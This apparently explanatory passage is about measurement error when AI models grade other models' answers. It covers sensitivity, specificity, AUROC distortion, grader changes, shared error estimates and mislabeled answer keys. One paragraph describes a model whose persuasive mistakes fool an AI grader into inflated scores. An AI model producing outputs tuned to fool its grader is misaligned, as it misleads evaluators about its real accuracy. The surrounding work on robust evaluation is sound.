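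The condition concerns how accurately a grader marks answers, not its general strength. A grader with a checked answer key may mark 95% of answers correctly on questions where no model gets more than half right, so the limit doesn't apply to it. The limit also doesn't apply to tasks where marking is much easier than answering. The theorem mainly limits graders that have to work out the answers themselves.

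In a test of metacognition, the limit can apply to only part of the data. Suppose a judge marks 75% of answers correctly and the small model gets 60% of answers right. The judge is more accurate overall, but the small model gets 80% of its confident answers right. If the judge marks those no more accurately than the rest, it saves at most half of the labels there. Marking errors on confident answers are also often the ones that distort the AUROC most.

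Some methods need no human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates the error rates of several imperfect measures by comparing them with one another. It assumes that the measures' errors are independent given each item's true label and observed features. That is doubtful for a panel of leading models, since their errors tend to coincide. The paper recommends methods that use human labels when people can supply them and independence is less credible.

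### The same answers under a new grader

Even if a clearly stronger reference model exists today, a better one will probably replace it next year. Suppose an evaluator switches to a new grader for the small model's 1,000 answers, which raises sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.98 and specificity from 0.85 to 0.95. Neither grader's errors depend on the small model's confidence.

| | Truth | Old grader | New grader |
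|---|---|---|---|
| Share marked correct | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.8% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The small model gave the same answers with the same confidence both times, but someone who compared the two reports would conclude that it had become less accurate and better at judging its own answers. If the old grader had instead marked 60 confident mistakes as correct, the small model's AUROC would have been 0.80, and the drop to 0.73 would make it look as if the model had become worse at judging its own answers.

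Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that absolute scores would probably vary more than pairwise comparisons when the judge model changes. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning about German law, the lenient judges scored models' solutions 6 to 18 points higher than a pool of human reviewers did. Rerunning one judge on the same solutions changed its scores much less, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. An evaluator who only repeats the test with the same judge would therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

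Rescaling the new judge's scores to match the old judge's solves only part of the problem. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared 17 methods of adjusting a judge's scores to fit human ratings. Fourteen of them significantly reduced the error, but the typical rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. The adjustments corrected how high the scores were but not how the items ranked. So if a new judge ranks the small model's hedges differently, rescaling won't restore the old AUROC.

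### Sharing one error estimate between two models

Hand-marking is expensive, so an evaluator who has measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity on one model may want to reuse them for the next. Fiedler tested this reuse with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The answer key gave the true accuracies. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used those rates to correct both models' scores on the rest.

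In biology this went badly wrong. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Share marked correct | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Weighted estimate with separate labels for each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the differences don't match exactly. With the shared correction, the better model was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, it was 22 points behind, and the interval also excluded zero.

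The judge treated the two models differently. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Gemma's raw score was too low. The correction then magnified the error. When both models share the same error rates, the formula for the difference reduces to

corrected difference = difference in share marked correct / J

where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers was 0.38, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33.

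The other judge also passed 75% of Gemma's correct answers, so the cause may have been something about those answers, such as too little written reasoning, rather than a quirk of either judge.

Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model didn't fully solve the problem. The usual correction with separate error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. The weighted estimate in the last row of the table, which uses the same kind of formula that Dorner and colleagues analyse, put the models in the right order but made Gemma's lead too large. Its interval, 6 to 24 points, didn't include the true value.

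Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two with an interval, as warning signs. In biology both signs were clear, since J was only 0.09 for Gemma and the difference was far from zero. In maths neither was clear, since the judges' J values were moderate and the intervals for the differences included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the two models were almost exactly equal. The weighted estimate with separate labels put the gap at about 1 point, with an interval that included the true gap. A small measured difference in J isn't enough to justify sharing error rates when two models are close.

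A new model can also be better than its predecessors at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Mowshowitz has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this. Suppose a rival of the small model gets 57% of the 1,000 questions right, but its mistakes are more persuasive, so the old grader marks only 70% of them wrong instead of 85%. The grader would mark 67% of the rival's answers correct. Adjusting that figure using the grader's error rates on the small model gives 65%, so the rival would appear to be 5 points better than the small model when it is 3 points worse.

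### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

With few human labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off, and so can the corrected accuracy. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this risk by restricting their estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity to ranges calculated from the human labels. Their method uses a small set of answers marked by both people and the judge, and a large set marked only by the judge. Within those ranges, it finds the combination of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that makes all these marks most likely.

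Suppose people have marked 40 of the small model's answers as wrong, and the grader failed 34 of them, a specificity of 0.85. The method would let the specificity vary between about 0.77 and 0.90. With 400 wrong answers, the range would be much narrower.

The ranges are deliberately narrow 75% intervals, so the true rate lies outside them in roughly one case in four. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for estimates that vary less. Dorner and colleagues' theorem covers only unbiased estimates, so it does not apply to their method.

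The gains are useful but modest. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. A version that used separate ranges for answers with higher and lower judge confidence reduced it by up to 30% compared with the best alternative, which makes a typical error about 16% smaller. The improvement was largest when there were few human labels.

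Even with bounds, it isn't safe to apply a judge's error rates measured on one model's answers to another model. Shen and colleagues assume that both sets of answers come from the same tested model. If an evaluator calculated the bounds from Qwen's biology answers, the judge's true sensitivity for Gemma would lie far outside them.

### Keeping scores comparable

An evaluator who changes the reference model can still compare new results with old ones by following four steps:

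1. *Freeze the old reference.* Keep its exact version, prompt, answer key and cutoffs, together with the tested models' answers and the marks it gave them. If the company behind it withdraws the model, these marks are the only link to the earlier results.
2. *Have both references mark a common set.* They should mark the same stored answers, so that changes in the tested model's behaviour can't affect the comparison. The set should include the answers that people have already marked. Fiedler points out that a new judge can use these as they are, so replacing the judge needn't require any new human labels.
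3. *Estimate the new reference's errors for each tested model separately*, and for confident and unsure answers.
4. *Report the reference's name and version with every score.* The report should also give the raw score, the correction method, and the sensitivity and specificity with their intervals.

Suppose the developer of the small model releases an update, and the new grader marks 66% of the updated model's answers correct. The same grader marks 60.8% of the original model's answers correct, so the gain is 5.2 points. Comparing the 66% with the 63% in the old report, which came from the old grader, would understate the gain as 3 points.

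Subtracting 2.2 points from every old score would be a mistake, because a grader's effect on a score depends on the tested model's accuracy. If each grader's error rates stayed the same, a model that is right 90% of the time would have scored 87.0% with the old grader and 88.7% with the new one, so the correct adjustment would be to add 1.7 points.

If people can mark only a few more answers, the ones the two graders disagree on are a good choice. If the graders made errors independently in the example, they would disagree on about 115 of the 1,000 answers. Marking those would establish how much more accurate the new grader is. It would not reveal mistakes that both graders make, so the evaluator would still need to mark a random sample of the answers they agree on.

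Changing the outside predictor in a contest is simpler because the tested model's recorded behaviour doesn't change. The evaluator can run the new predictor on the old records and publish its score beside the old predictor's.

Companies that run public rankings face the same problem. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of one of its tests, adding a grading prompt and correcting errors and ambiguities in the answer keys. Readers can at least tell from the version number that a model's scores before and after the change may differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

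### When the experts are wrong

Every method that uses human labels assumes that people can tell which answers are right, which becomes harder as the tested models improve. The reviewers in *BenGER* graded solutions without knowing who had written them, and the highest and lowest grades for the same solution were about 24 points apart. The reviewers were therefore a noisier standard than the judge model, although a judge can grade consistently and still be wrong.

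Expert panels change over time, as models do. *EuroExec* (2026) used experts to evaluate models on decisions that European executives face. It acknowledges that another group of experts would have produced different numbers. As the original experts become unavailable, it becomes impractical to add newer models to the comparison without repeating the whole study.

Answer keys can contain more errors than expected, particularly in tests built from questions that earlier models failed. A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the key is wrong, so collecting failures also collects faulty labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied this problem in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images for testing image recognition. Of the five best models' apparent errors, 42% to 48% were on images whose labels people or judge models had flagged as wrong. In the half of the set that had human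 corrections, 32% of the labels were wrong. Correcting them raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5% but barely changed the models' ranking.

Such errors can distort a test of self-knowledge much more than a ranking, and the distortion grows with the tested model's accuracy. Suppose 4% of the entries in a key are wrong, at random, and a model's correct answers to those questions count as mistakes. For the small model, this reduces the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.74. Suppose a strong model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, is confident about 90% of its correct answers and is unsure about 70% of its mistakes, which gives it a true AUROC of 0.80. The faulty entries turn 38 of its correct answers into apparent mistakes, and it was confident about 34 of them. Because it made only 50 real mistakes, its measured AUROC falls to 0.67. The strong model would appear to have worse self-knowledge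 than the small one, mainly because it was confident in correct answers that the key marked wrong.

Dorner and colleagues' theorem also applies to human annotators. If their majority vote is less accurate at marking than the tested model is at answering, their labels can replace at most half of the labels needed from a better source, however many annotators the evaluator hires.

Experts should therefore recheck the answer key when a strong model disagrees with it, ideally with the model's argument in front of them. Models can help find suspect labels, but not reliably. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, two judge models together found about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator identified in one part of ImageNet-Hard, but almost none in another set of images.

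Reviewing only the answers marked wrong creates a bias, because each correction can only raise the tested model's score. Some answers are marked correct because the model's answer matches a mistake in the answer key, and checking disagreements would not find these. The experts should also review a random sample of the answers marked correct, without knowing how any answer was marked or how confident the model was.
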